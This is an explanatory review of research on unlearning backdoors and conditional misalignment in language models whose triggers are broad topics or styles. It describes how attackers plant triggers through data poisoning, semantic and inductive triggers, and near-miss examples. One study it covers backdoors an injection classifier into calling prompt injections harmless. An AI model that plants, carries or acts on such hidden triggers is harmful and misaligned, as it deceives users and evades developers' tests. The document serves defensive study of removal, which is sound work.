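# Unlearning a conditional behavior whose trigger is a broad region of meaning

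## What is a conditional behavior, and when is its trigger diffuse?

A conditional behavior is something a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, does only when its input has a certain property, called the trigger. A model can have such a behavior and still respond normally to almost everything. The trigger can be as small as one odd phrase or as large as a subject of conversation, and its size matters a lot to anyone who wants to train the behavior away.

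Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a model with a small trigger, the phrase "Quartz ledger:". Without the phrase, the model answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and guesses Quito, the model answers Lima. When the phrase comes before the same question, the model agrees that the answer is Quito.

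*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPT-4o model trained on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. After training, the model never gave a misaligned answer, roughly a harmful or malicious one, to "How do I make a quick buck?" When the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% of its answers were misaligned. It also gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip, but never to a user bored on a road trip. The phrases "maritime industry" and "fishing trip" have no words in common, but both relate to the sea.

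A trigger is diffuse if many differently worded inputs share it without having any fixed string in common. Someone who knows that the trigger is "Quartz ledger:" can put that string in front of a thousand different questions, train the model to answer them all properly, and be fairly confident that the training covers the trigger. Someone who has only noticed that a fishing trip triggers the behavior can write training examples about fishing trips, and perhaps harbors, but would have to guess whether naval history or a seafood dinner also triggers it, and whether the training would carry over to those topics.

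### How conditional behaviors get into a model

Developers first train a language model on a vast amount of text and then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses they want. Each step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the wanted response more probable. Fine-tuning can install a conditional behavior, and it is also the most obvious way to remove one. Targeted unlearning fine-tunes the model on known triggering inputs, either to make normal responses more probable or to make the unwanted ones less probable. Untargeted training is further training on data that contains neither the trigger nor the behavior, in the hope that the behavior fades.

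A backdoor is a conditional behavior that somebody planted. The usual method is data poisoning, in which an attacker who controls part of the training data adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from model poisoning, in which the attacker runs or alters the training itself and hands over a finished model. In either case, most of the training examples can be ordinary, which is why the model appears normal in standard tests.

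The standard measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the planted behavior. In Khilar's models this rate is close to 100%, while accuracy on questions without the phrase stays at about 88%. The rate means little unless we also know how often the behavior appears without the trigger, so Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, report the probability of the malicious action both with and without the trigger. Their planted backdoors score roughly 100% and 0%. The maritime question scores 4.3% and 0%, which is a far weaker behavior but still a conditional one, because the two probabilities differ.

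Some behaviors score above zero even without the trigger. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) planted slanted opinions about topics such as Joe Biden and OpenAI. They had another model grade each answer for negativity and converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. The model without any backdoor scored 0.13, so removing this kind of bias means returning the score to about its original level rather than to zero.

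Many conditional behaviors were not planted by anyone. Dubiński and colleagues were studying emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. When it appears only if the prompt contains cues from those examples, they call it conditional misalignment. Nobody chose the sea as a trigger in that work. Commercial models have accidental triggers too. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 could respond to "Is 5+8=13?" by saying the sum was incorrect and then giving 13 as the correct answer. They attribute such failures to accidental correlations in the training data between certain phrasings or formats and certain kinds of response. When they reworded such prompts twenty times while keeping the substance, the failure rates dropped only slightly, so the triggers are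 broader than an exact wording. In cases like these, no one, including the developer, has a list of the triggers.

Some of the later evidence comes from inside the network. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents every token (a word or a piece of one) as a long list of numbers, and these are its internal activations. One can treat such a list as a point in a space of very many dimensions. An activation direction is then a direction in that space along which some property of the input varies. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give the common way to estimate one: average the activations over examples that have the property, average them over examples that lack it, and subtract,

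δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

For a backdoor, the two groups are responses to triggered prompts and responses to ordinary ones.

### Strings, styles and subjects

Fixed strings are the easiest triggers to plant and the ones researchers have studied most. The attacker inserts the string into some of the training prompts and changes the responses to match. For example, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) uses sequences of three random words, and *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model in which nine tokens of Latin switch the output from English to French. Khilar points out that training on one phrase plausibly makes near-variants of it work too, so even these triggers may cover a little more than the exact string.

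Readers can easily confuse the topic of a model's output with the topic of its trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a model that adds a remark about whales to otherwise helpful answers in response to a fixed code. Unlike the sea model, it isn't triggered by a topic, and conversations about whales are no more likely than others to set it off.

Triggers of style or syntax have no string in common. The attacker rewrites training prompts so that they keep their meaning and take on a certain form. In one example that Fendley and colleagues quote, "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure", and the trigger is the opening subordinate clause. Huang and colleagues use a formal, bureaucratic register as one trigger and the French language as another. (Terms vary here. Das and colleagues call a backdoor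 "syntactically triggered" when it depends on specific tokens, which is close to the opposite of what most people would guess.)

When the trigger is a topic or situation, the attacker doesn't need to alter the prompts. They can pick out inputs that already have the property and change only the responses. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proposed corrupting a classifier's output for a whole group of inputs, which the attacker chooses by shared features or by automatic clustering. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation*, define a semantic backdoor as one whose trigger is a natural feature of the input and whose attacker modifies no input. Their standard example is an image classifier that has learned from mislabeled photographs to call green cars frogs. For language models, Das and colleagues describe virtual prompt injection,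 in which the attacker has a capable model write slanted answers to questions on some topic, then trains the victim model on the unaltered questions with those answers.

Triggers that are situations can be more intricate than triggers that are topics. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained one model to turn inappropriately romantic when a user discloses acute emotional vulnerability. Another reacts to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter and is meant to ignore mere mentions of the books. A third slants its answer only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. To define these triggers sharply, they included near-misses in the training data, which are prompts that resemble the trigger but keep a normal response. So a diffuse trigger need not be vague. The fish recipes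 came with no near-misses about boats or harbors, so the training data did not define where that trigger's region ends.

Some triggers don't fit neatly into one category. One trigger in Huang and colleagues' experiments is any address in a block of 65,536 internet addresses that all begin with the same digits. A trigger can also be the absence of something. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a model that does badly on multiple-choice questions unless a password is present, so nearly every such question triggers the bad performance.

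For removal, a more useful distinction is whether a triggered prompt has an untriggered counterpart that calls for much the same answer. Kim and colleagues define a trigger as a set of strings together with an insertion rule τ, which turns an ordinary prompt x into a triggered prompt τ(x). Deleting the string recovers the ordinary prompt, which gives a good idea of what the model should have said. A formal prompt also has a counterpart, since it can be rewritten casually and still ask for much the same answer. The maritime question has no such counterpart, because removing the sea leaves a different question with a different right answer. Dubiński and colleagues did pair their prompts this way, which works well for comparing rates of misalignment, but the model's answer to the plain question can't serve as the training target for the maritime one. The normal response has to come from another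 source, such as a clean model or a human writer.

### The removal problem in symbols

Write θ for the weights of the model as one finds it, and b_θ(x) for the probability that its response to input x shows the unwanted behavior. The trigger region T is the set of all inputs that set the behavior off:

T = { x : b_θ(x) ≥ c },

where the threshold c lies above whatever rate a normal model would show. The known triggers S are the part of T that the person doing the removal actually has. The retention data R are ordinary prompts with good responses, which go into the training so that the model's other abilities survive. In its simplest form, removal training looks for new weights θ′ that make the following quantity small:

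L(θ′) = average over S of ℓ(x, normal response) + λ · average over R of ℓ(x, good response).

The penalty ℓ grows as the model with weights θ′ assigns less probability to the wanted response, and λ sets how much the retention data count. The removal succeeds if the average of b_θ′(x) over all of T falls below a small threshold ε and behavior on R stays the same.

The difficulty is visible in the formula. L has no term for inputs that lie in T but outside S. Whatever happens to the behavior there happens as a side effect, because the same weights produce the responses to both sets of inputs. A model that has dropped the behavior altogether and a model that has merely learned an exception for S can score equally well. To tell them apart one needs held-out triggers, inputs from T that played no part in the removal training. The transfer of removal is the drop in the behavior on those:

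transfer = average of b_θ(x) over held-out triggers − average of b_θ′(x) over the same triggers.

When a trigger is diffuse, the average over T depends on how one weights the inputs, and nobody can list every possible conversation about the sea. A model that averages 1% may also misbehave every time on one subtopic, if that subtopic makes up a hundredth of the total. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) likewise defines a successful attack by an overall rate, requiring only that a chosen fraction of the targeted group receive the attacker's label.

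Without knowing where T ends, one also can't be sure that the retention data R lie outside it. A few accidental sea prompts in R would do no harm, and might help, if their answers were sound. But if the suspect model wrote the answers, training on R could bring the behavior back.

### What counts as removal

People use "removal" to mean at least three different results, and much of the apparent disagreement about whether removal works comes from confusing them.

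The weakest result is that the behavior no longer appears on the known triggers. Training optimizes for this directly, so a competent attempt should achieve it, and by itself it is little evidence of unlearning.

A stronger claim is that the behavior no longer appears anywhere in T. Sun and colleagues set a similar goal, requiring the backdoor's success rate to fall below a threshold while the network's accuracy barely changes. Kim and colleagues require the repaired model to answer each triggered prompt as the original model answered the same prompt without the trigger. When the trigger is a known, fixed string, the stronger claim adds little to the weakest one, because S and T differ only in the text around the string. When the trigger is diffuse, S and T can differ greatly, and it is uncertain whether the behavior can be removed from all of T.

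The most demanding standard is that slight retraining can't bring the behavior back. Fendley and colleagues measure a backdoor's persistence as its attack success rate after the model is later modified, for example by fine-tuning or a defense. The same measurement can be used to test a repair, by fine-tuning the repaired model a little and checking whether the rate rises again. Such relearning tests are common in work on removing knowledge from models. They give evidence about whether training has erased a behavior or only suppressed it, and a model that doesn't show the behavior anywhere in T can still fail them.

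Huang and colleagues showed that a model can largely stop performing a conditional behavior while still detecting its trigger. They trained their models to output a recognition phrase whenever a trigger was present, so that they could score detection of the trigger separately from the malicious action. They then fine-tuned some of the models to acknowledge the trigger and decline the action. In all three models that they scored this way, the malicious action almost disappeared, but the recognition phrase still appeared every time.

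## How far does a learned trigger spread beyond the training examples?

The training examples for a backdoor usually fit many rules, and whoever plants the backdoor doesn't choose which one the model learns. If P is the set of training prompts paired with the unwanted response and C is the set paired with a normal one, then any condition that holds for everything in P and nothing in C fits the data perfectly. If every prompt in P opens with the same phrase, the condition could be the whole phrase, one word of it, its general form or its meaning. These conditions agree on the training data but can disagree on almost all other prompts, so the trigger region T depends on which one the model learns. In experiments, T often extends beyond prompts that contain the exact phrase, sometimes in ways nobody would have guessed.

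### One phrase, two triggers

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned small models to label user prompts as either harmless or prompt injections, which are attempts to override an AI system's instructions. The training data included 25 injections labeled harmless, each beginning with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are numbered documents that set out internet standards.) Lelle then added about forty different prefixes to test injections and counted how often the model labeled the injections harmless. The Llama figures come from the two of three training runs in which the model learned the backdoor.

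| Prefix | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| The trained phrase | 100% | 90–97% |
| Other RFCs, with a section number | 92% | 21–26% |
| Other authorities, with a section number | 20% | 43–48% |
| Other authorities, without a section number | 16% | 54–59% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 19–22% |

In Qwen, the trigger spread from one phrase to RFC citations and more or less stopped there. Almost any RFC citation set off the behavior, but "per ISO 27001 section 4.2.1", which has the same form, belonged to a group that mostly failed to. Lelle had expected the models to learn a more general pattern, something like a technical authority followed by a section number.

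Llama, trained on the same data, instead learned to require a prefix that began with the lowercase letters "per". Prefixes of that kind worked 84% to 90% of the time and all others 6% to 10%. One of Lelle's random control phrases, "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", worked 85% to 90% of the time, apparently because Llama's tokenizer splits "perfunctory" so that its first token is the same "per" that opens the trained phrase. The trained phrase in capitals worked only 5% to 8% of the time.

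The trigger region also widened as more poisoned examples made the backdoor more reliable. With 20 examples, Qwen responded to the exact phrase 53% of the time and to other RFC citations 26% of the time. With 25, those rates rose to 100% and 92%. The spread also depended on the phrase. When Lelle used "system override authorized by admin token A7X" instead, the trigger still worked with a changed verb or ending but not with changed capitalization, and no other kind of prefix activated it.

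Some trigger phrases spread fairly little beyond their exact wording. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), the trigger "tell me seriously" worked 99% of the time on a film-review task, but "seriously" alone worked 21% of the time.

### Shared words or shared meaning?

Lelle's triggers depend on tokens, but Saxena (2026) argues in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* that other learned triggers depend on meaning. Saxena fine-tuned three models, Qwen 2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on bad medical advice. Every user prompt ended with an instruction to put the response between a start tag and an end tag. The data contained no good advice, so C in the notation above was empty, and a model that always misbehaved would have fitted the data perfectly.

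None of the three did that. On eight open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, they gave misaligned answers 0.0% to 1.0% of the time without the tag instruction and 12.2% to 22.8% of the time with it. So a model can learn a conditional behavior without seeing any counterexamples during fine-tuning. Presumably its earlier training provided the contrast, since the model already behaved well on ordinary prompts and nothing in the new data specifically trained it to stop.

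Saxena then reworded the trigger for the Qwen model. In this test, the original instruction produced 21.8% misaligned answers, a direct paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer one 10.0%. In another experiment, the training prompts required responses to start with "it looks like a duck". That phrase and "it walks like a duck" each produced 17.5% misaligned answers, while "it's probably a duck" produced 15.0% and "it quacks like a duck" 23.8%.

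Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning and not to surface wording. A skeptic could doubt that the data support this conclusion, because both paraphrases still name the two tags and every duck phrase contains the word "duck".

A model triggered by those tokens, as Lelle's Llama was by "per", would give the same results. Testing whether the model responds to meaning requires a phrase with the same meaning but none of the same words, and an unrelated phrase, such as "it looks like rain", as a control, but Saxena reports neither.

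The samples are also small, and a single model, GPT-4o, judged every answer. The paper reports 400 answers per condition, but the duck rates are all multiples of 1.25%, which is consistent with 80. If there were 80, the rates of 23.8% for quacking and 17.5% for the trained phrase would represent 19 and 14 misaligned answers, a difference far too small to show that quacking works better. The large gap between prompts with and without the trigger is much more reliable, as is the finding that rewording weakens the trigger without disabling it.

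### From fish recipes to the sea

Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence that a trigger spreads by meaning, because some of their test prompts share almost no wording with the training data. They trained their recipe models only on requests for recipes, and the safe recipes for other dishes taught the models to behave well on ordinary cooking requests. They then tested the models on sea-themed versions of eight standard questions.

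The behavior spread well beyond cooking, but unevenly. When poisoned fish recipes made up a fifth of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a question about guests for a seafood dinner party only 1.4% of the time. That was a third of the rate for the maritime question, even though seafood is much closer to the recipes. Rates rose with the share of poisoned recipes. GPT-4.1 also gave misaligned answers to several of the plain questions, even when only a tenth of the recipes contained poison, so its trigger region extended beyond sea-related topics.

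The same team also trained models on mixtures of ordinary chat data and insecure code, meaning programs with security holes that the assistant doesn't mention. Training on insecure code alone causes emergent misalignment on all sorts of questions. With the mixtures, this misalignment seemed to go away. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 less than 2.1%. The researchers then added a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With this prompt and only 20% insecure code in the training mix, misaligned answers rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1, even though the questions still had nothing to do with programming.

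Other hints of programming also triggered the misalignment, including a web application template around the question and, more weakly, a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. When the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on bad security advice instead of insecure code, a request to explain things as if to "a complete beginner" brought out the misalignment, even though that cue concerns the person asking and doesn't mention security.

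Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can fit the harmful examples in two ways, by shifting the model's general tendencies or by tying the behavior to cues in the prompt. Training on ordinary chat data discourages the general shift but has little effect on the tie to cues. If that's right, the ordinary data determine where the behavior has to stop. Prompts unlike either kind of data could trigger the behavior or not, perhaps depending on how closely the model's internal activations resemble those for the harmful examples.

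### Prompts that forbid the behavior can set it off

Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model from learning unwanted behavior from bad training examples. During fine-tuning, the developer adds a system prompt that requests or excuses the behavior, then removes it at deployment. Since the prompt already accounts for the bad examples, training does less to change how the model behaves without it. But putting the same text before every bad example is also how an attacker would plant a trigger.

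Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on a dataset of 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions in a distinctive format, whose answers match Adolf Hitler's biography. GPT-4.1 models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time when a user asked their name in that format. The researchers then repeated the training with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This suppressed the claim in nine of ten models when they were tested without a system prompt. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the rate of the claim was close to 100%.

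The behavior also returned with prompts absent from training, such as "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which forbids what the inoculation prompt requests. Results varied a lot between training runs that differed only in their random seed. With the prompt about being funny, some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

In control models trained without inoculation, the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69%, so some of its effect probably doesn't come from its resemblance to the inoculation prompt. All these tests also kept the distinctive question format. Without it, the researchers saw nothing unusual, so the trigger was a combination of format and system prompt.

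In a related experiment on insecure code, the inoculation prompt described the model as a "malicious, evil assistant". After training, the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" was enough to produce misaligned answers. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained on secure code.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, found similar triggers in smaller open models. The unwanted behavior came back under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its grammar, reused its key words or mentioned the subject of the training data. For models inoculated with "You give dangerous extreme sports advice", the test prompts included the same sentence with "do not" added and "You work at an adventure sports retailer helping customers choose equipment". But another setup, in which the unwanted trait was a poetic style, showed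 no clear new trigger.

They also tried replacing the inoculation prompt with extra weights that produce the unwanted trait. They attached these weights during fine-tuning and removed them afterward. In three setups where inoculation prompts had created unexpected triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of this method, which suggests that the models had learned to condition on the fixed prompt.

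#### A trigger that stayed narrow

An inoculation prompt can also produce a narrow trigger. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a prompt asking the model to answer personal questions as "a well-known 20th-century person" might. The models never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so about 90% of the time with the inoculation prompt. Deleting either "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt prevented the claim. Asking for answers in the manner of "a notable figure from the 20th century" often still triggered it, though this version shared few of the original words. The trigger covered a narrow range of meanings but a fairly wide range of wordings, which is good evidence that a model can learn a condition on meaning.

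Even in these models, how far the trigger spreads depends on which behavior one measures. Some prompts that never made the models claim to be Hitler still made them give misaligned answers to other questions more often.

The source of the training responses also matters. Training a model on on-policy data, which are responses it generated itself, changes it less. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. Given the exact inoculation prompt later, GPT-4.1 produced 11.6% misaligned answers if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning produced none. On-policy data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially, but not Qwen3-32B.

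Reasoning traces, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, also helped. After training on another model's ordinary responses, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 18.4% misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt. When the other model reasoned before responding, the rate fell to 6.3% if the reasoning was deleted from the training data and to 3.1% if it was kept. One possible reason is that the reasoning explains the wrong answer within each example ("the user wants an incorrect answer"), so the model may be less likely to attribute it to something else.

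### Triggers that never appear in training

In an inductive backdoor, the trigger is missing from the training data, and the model infers it from a pattern in the examples. Betley, Cocola and colleagues introduced the term in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). They trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film of the series, where the robot protects people. When a prompt said that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the robot's murderous goals from that film. The training data contained neither that trigger nor that behavior, but the model could supply both because it already knew the films.

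In the Hitler dataset from the same paper, by contrast, the distinctive format does appear in training, and the model infers only the identity behind the answers. The maritime questions fall between these two cases, since the fish recipes are related to the sea but don't mention the maritime industry.

Removing an inductive backdoor is hard to plan because the trigger doesn't appear in the training data, so searching that data for suspicious prompts won't find it. No trigger may be known until someone happens to try the right year. *Lilith* (2026) considers how an attacker could exploit a similar gap by planting malicious behavior with one trigger and later activating it with a family of others that were absent from the victim model's training.

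### Does the behavior leak without the trigger?

A trigger region can also grow until it includes ordinary prompts, and the behavior is then hardly conditional. This seems to be uncommon with short fixed triggers. Lelle's Qwen model detected 92% of untriggered injections when trained without poisoned examples and 90% when trained with fifty. Hughes, Xing and colleagues planted triggers that made models comply with harmful requests, using six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Most of the models showed no sign of the planted behavior when the single-token trigger was absent.

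*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) reports false activation rates for backdoored models that can use software tools. On 5,000 general-purpose queries, the rate was 0.8% to 1.2% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for triggers of two or more words. A likely reason is that two particular words seldom appear together by chance.

Even when the planted behavior doesn't leak, the rest of the model may change. Hughes and colleagues found that their backdoored models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, differed from that of models fine-tuned on clean data by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points. They also added thousands of random tokens to harmful requests, one at a time, and found many that set off the behavior without having been planted as triggers. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked only around the middle of the list. *Defense Against LLM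 Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful responses.

It isn't clear that all these tokens belong to the trigger's region. Fine-tuning on harmful responses can weaken a model's refusals in general, and then a stray token may work simply because the model has become easy to push into compliance. Riché and colleagues define a measure that removes part of this ambiguity. If u(P) is the rate of unwanted behavior under a test prompt P, and N is a neutral prompt, then

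strength of P = [u(P) − u(N)] in the trained model − [u(P) − u(N)] in the original model.

The subtraction removes any effect that P already had before fine-tuning. They add that if a model fine-tuned on safe data also reacts to P, one can't confidently attribute the reaction to the method being tested.

Leakage can be much worse when the harmful data overlap with everyday subjects. Saxena's models trained on risky financial advice gave misaligned answers 6.25% to 16.25% of the time without the tag instruction, compared with 21.25% to 40.0% with it. Adding 20% good advice to the data reduced the rate without the tag from 16.25% to 2.5% for Qwen and from 6.25% to zero for Gemma. Good data therefore helped in finance, although it made little difference in the medical experiments and Saxena says it plays no role in creating the boundary. Saxena attributes the leakage in finance to ideas such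 as risk and return, which appear in so much general text that a model can't easily keep the bad advice separate. This is plausible, but no experiment in the paper tests it.

### What sets the width

The most direct way to control how broad a trigger region becomes is to include contrasting examples in the training data, such as the near-misses that Haselhorst and colleagues wrote for their Harry Potter trigger. But near-misses only constrain the region where someone thought to add them. An attacker who wants a precise trigger can write them deliberately, while a developer who creates a conditional behavior by accident won't have written any.

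When the training data don't settle how far a trigger spreads, the outcome depends on the model's earlier training and on chance. The difference between Lelle's Qwen and Llama results shows this for single tokens. Dubiński and colleagues found a similar difference with a broader cue, after training models on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. When they put unrelated questions in a classroom setting, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o only 0.3%. More harmful data doesn't always produce a stronger reaction. In the insecure-code mixtures, the average rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

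None of these influences gives the region a boundary that a person would recognize. Someone who saw Lelle's training data would naturally describe the trigger as a citation of an internet standard. That description includes the trained phrase in capitals, which hardly ever triggers the behavior in the Llama model, and leaves out "perfunctory effervescent loquacity", which nearly always does. A person who wrote removal examples from the description would mostly write RFC citations and would have no reason to include the word "perfunctory".

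## Why might training on known triggers miss the rest of the region?

The removal loss L from the first section constrains the model only on the known triggers S and the retention data R. A large model has far more weights than these sets have examples, so many settings of the weights fit both sets equally well. Two models with such settings can give completely different answers to a question about lighthouses.

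*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) describes the same problem for deleting training data. A model that fits all its data perfectly already has the lowest possible loss on the retained data, so that loss can't be used to distinguish an unlearned model from the original. The paper therefore defines the unlearned model as the simplest one that fits the retained data, for example the one with the smallest weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on known triggers usually has no such rule for choosing among solutions. The solution it reaches depends on the optimizer and the starting model, which already has the behavior.

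### Three changes that fit the same data

Suppose a model gives harmful advice whenever a question is about the sea, and someone trains it on questions about fishing trips and harbors until it answers all of them well. At least three changes in the model could explain the improvement.

Training may have erased the behavior, so that the model no longer tends to give the harmful advice in response to anything. Held-out triggers would then be safe, as would unsuspected triggers for the same behavior. Erasure isn't always desirable, though, because if the planted behavior is switching into French, the model would lose its ability to use French.

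Training may instead have cut the link between the behavior and a shared internal feature, roughly "this is about the sea". The behavior would then also become less frequent on held-out triggers, to the extent that it depended on that feature there. The model would still recognize text about the sea, and an unrelated trigger for the same advice would still work.

Training may instead have added an exception for the known cues. The model would then answer well about fishing trips and harbors but still give harmful advice about lighthouses as often as before, though it might improve somewhat on prompts that closely resemble the known ones.

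The models that Huang and colleagues trained to decline the malicious action announced the trigger every time, so they could still detect it. That result fits two explanations equally well: training may have cut the link between detecting the trigger and acting on it, or it may have added an exception for the triggers used in training.

Training can make each of these changes either by weakening the weights that produce the behavior or by adding new ones that counteract it. In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to tell which had happened after training a small Llama model to forget facts about celebrities. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the forgotten answer by multiplying its activation by the gradient of that probability. With most standard methods, negative contributions grew more than positive ones shrank. They then retrained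 the models on a tenth of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on the rest rose from zero to between 18% and 68% for the six existing methods, compared with 15% for their own method, which penalizes new negative contributions.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) explains this kind of recovery by a single inhibitor that covers all the forgotten material, so that retraining on part of the material removes the inhibition from the rest. An inhibitor that broad would also suppress the behavior on held-out triggers, though it would be easy to undo.

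### A worked example

A small linear model shows how training could partly weaken the link between the whole region and the behavior, and partly teach an exception for the known triggers. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

Let z be the behavior's logit, so the model shows the behavior with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Before removal training, z is +4 throughout the region, a probability of about 98%. Every input in the region has a shared feature of size s, which produces the behavior, and a feature of size 1 that is unique to its cue. Removal training must lower z by 8 on n known cues, to −4, a probability of about 2%.

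Let u be the amount by which training lowers the weight on the shared feature, and v the amount by which it lowers the weight on each known cue. The cues are all alike, so v is the same for each. Fitting the training data requires

su + v = 8.

Many pairs of u and v satisfy this. If v = 0, training has cut the link, and if u = 0, it has added n exceptions. Now assume that training makes the smallest change that fits, where the size of a change is the sum of the squared changes in the weights. The shared weight counts k times as much as the others because the retention data penalize moving it. Substituting v = 8 − su gives the cost

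C(u) = ku² + n(8 − su)².

Setting the derivative 2ku − 2ns(8 − su) to zero gives u = 8ns/(k + ns²). A held-out input has the shared feature but none of the known cues, so its logit falls by only su, which is

8 · ns² / (k + ns²).

| Known cues (n) | Shared feature (s) | Cost factor (k) | Fall in held-out logit | Behavior on held-out triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 | 8% |
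| 9 | 1 | 1 | 7.2 | 4% |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 6.4 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 92% |
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.8 | 96% |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.0 | 50% |

In every row, the behavior falls to 2% on the known cues, so a test on those cues couldn't distinguish the last row from the third.

The result depends only on ns²/k. More cues help because every cue pushes on the shared weight, but only one pushes on each cue-specific weight. Doubling the strength of the shared feature helps as much as quadrupling the number of cues. The smallest change always combines exceptions for individual cues with a cut to the shared weight. Exceptions alone would require a change of 64n and a cut alone 64k/s², while combining them requires less than either. If real fine-tuning resembles this model, partial transfer should be the usual outcome.

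The formula assumes that all inputs carry the shared feature equally. Suppose a held-out input carries it at half strength but still starts with a logit of +4 because something else about it contributes. Training then lowers its logit half as far. With four known cues and s = k = 1, the probability of the behavior falls only to 69% on that input, compared with 8% on a typical held-out input. Real networks are also nonlinear and can form new features during fine-tuning, including one that separates the known cues from everything else.

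### Does training make the smallest change?

For linear models it does. Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, study a linear model that learns one regression task after another. If gradient descent starts from weights w and runs until it fits the new task perfectly, it ends at

w′ = w − X⁺(Xw − y),

where the rows of X are the new examples, y contains their targets and X⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of X. This is the point closest to w that fits the new examples. Every gradient step adds some combination of the training examples' own feature vectors, so training never moves the weights in a direction that none of the examples use.

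Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks*, prove something similar for a class of deep networks. They add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the old weights. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the best solution approaches, up to rescaling, the nearest weights that classify all the new examples correctly by a fixed margin. Gradient descent may not find that solution, and a deep network can have several nearest solutions. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the nearest weights would sever the link between trigger and behavior or add an exception to it. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) makes the looser point that gradient descent on very large networks is likely to stop near where it started, and stresses that this depends on using gradient descent. Language models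 are usually fine-tuned with related optimizers such as Adam.

What counts as a small change can vary too. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) analyze networks simple enough to solve exactly, in which each input passes through its own pair of weights. Depending on the scale of the initial weights, fine-tuning minimizes something close to either the sum of squares or the sum of absolute values, and the latter favors changing few features. They don't study removal, but using the sum of absolute values in the worked example would make the effect on held-out triggers all or nothing. The penalty becomes ku + n(8 − su), which is a straight line in u, so the minimum lies at one end of u's range. If ns is greater than k, the whole change goes through the shared weight and the held-out triggers fall to 2%. If ns is less than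 k, they stay at 98%. With s = 1 and k = 9, training on eight cues would leave the held-out triggers unchanged, while training on ten would lower them to 2%.

In some regimes of the theory, fine-tuning can also change a feature more easily if pretraining used it heavily. That would favor cutting the link, since the model already relies on the shared feature. But in the theory, the network's output weights are reset between pretraining and fine-tuning, which doesn't happen in removal training.

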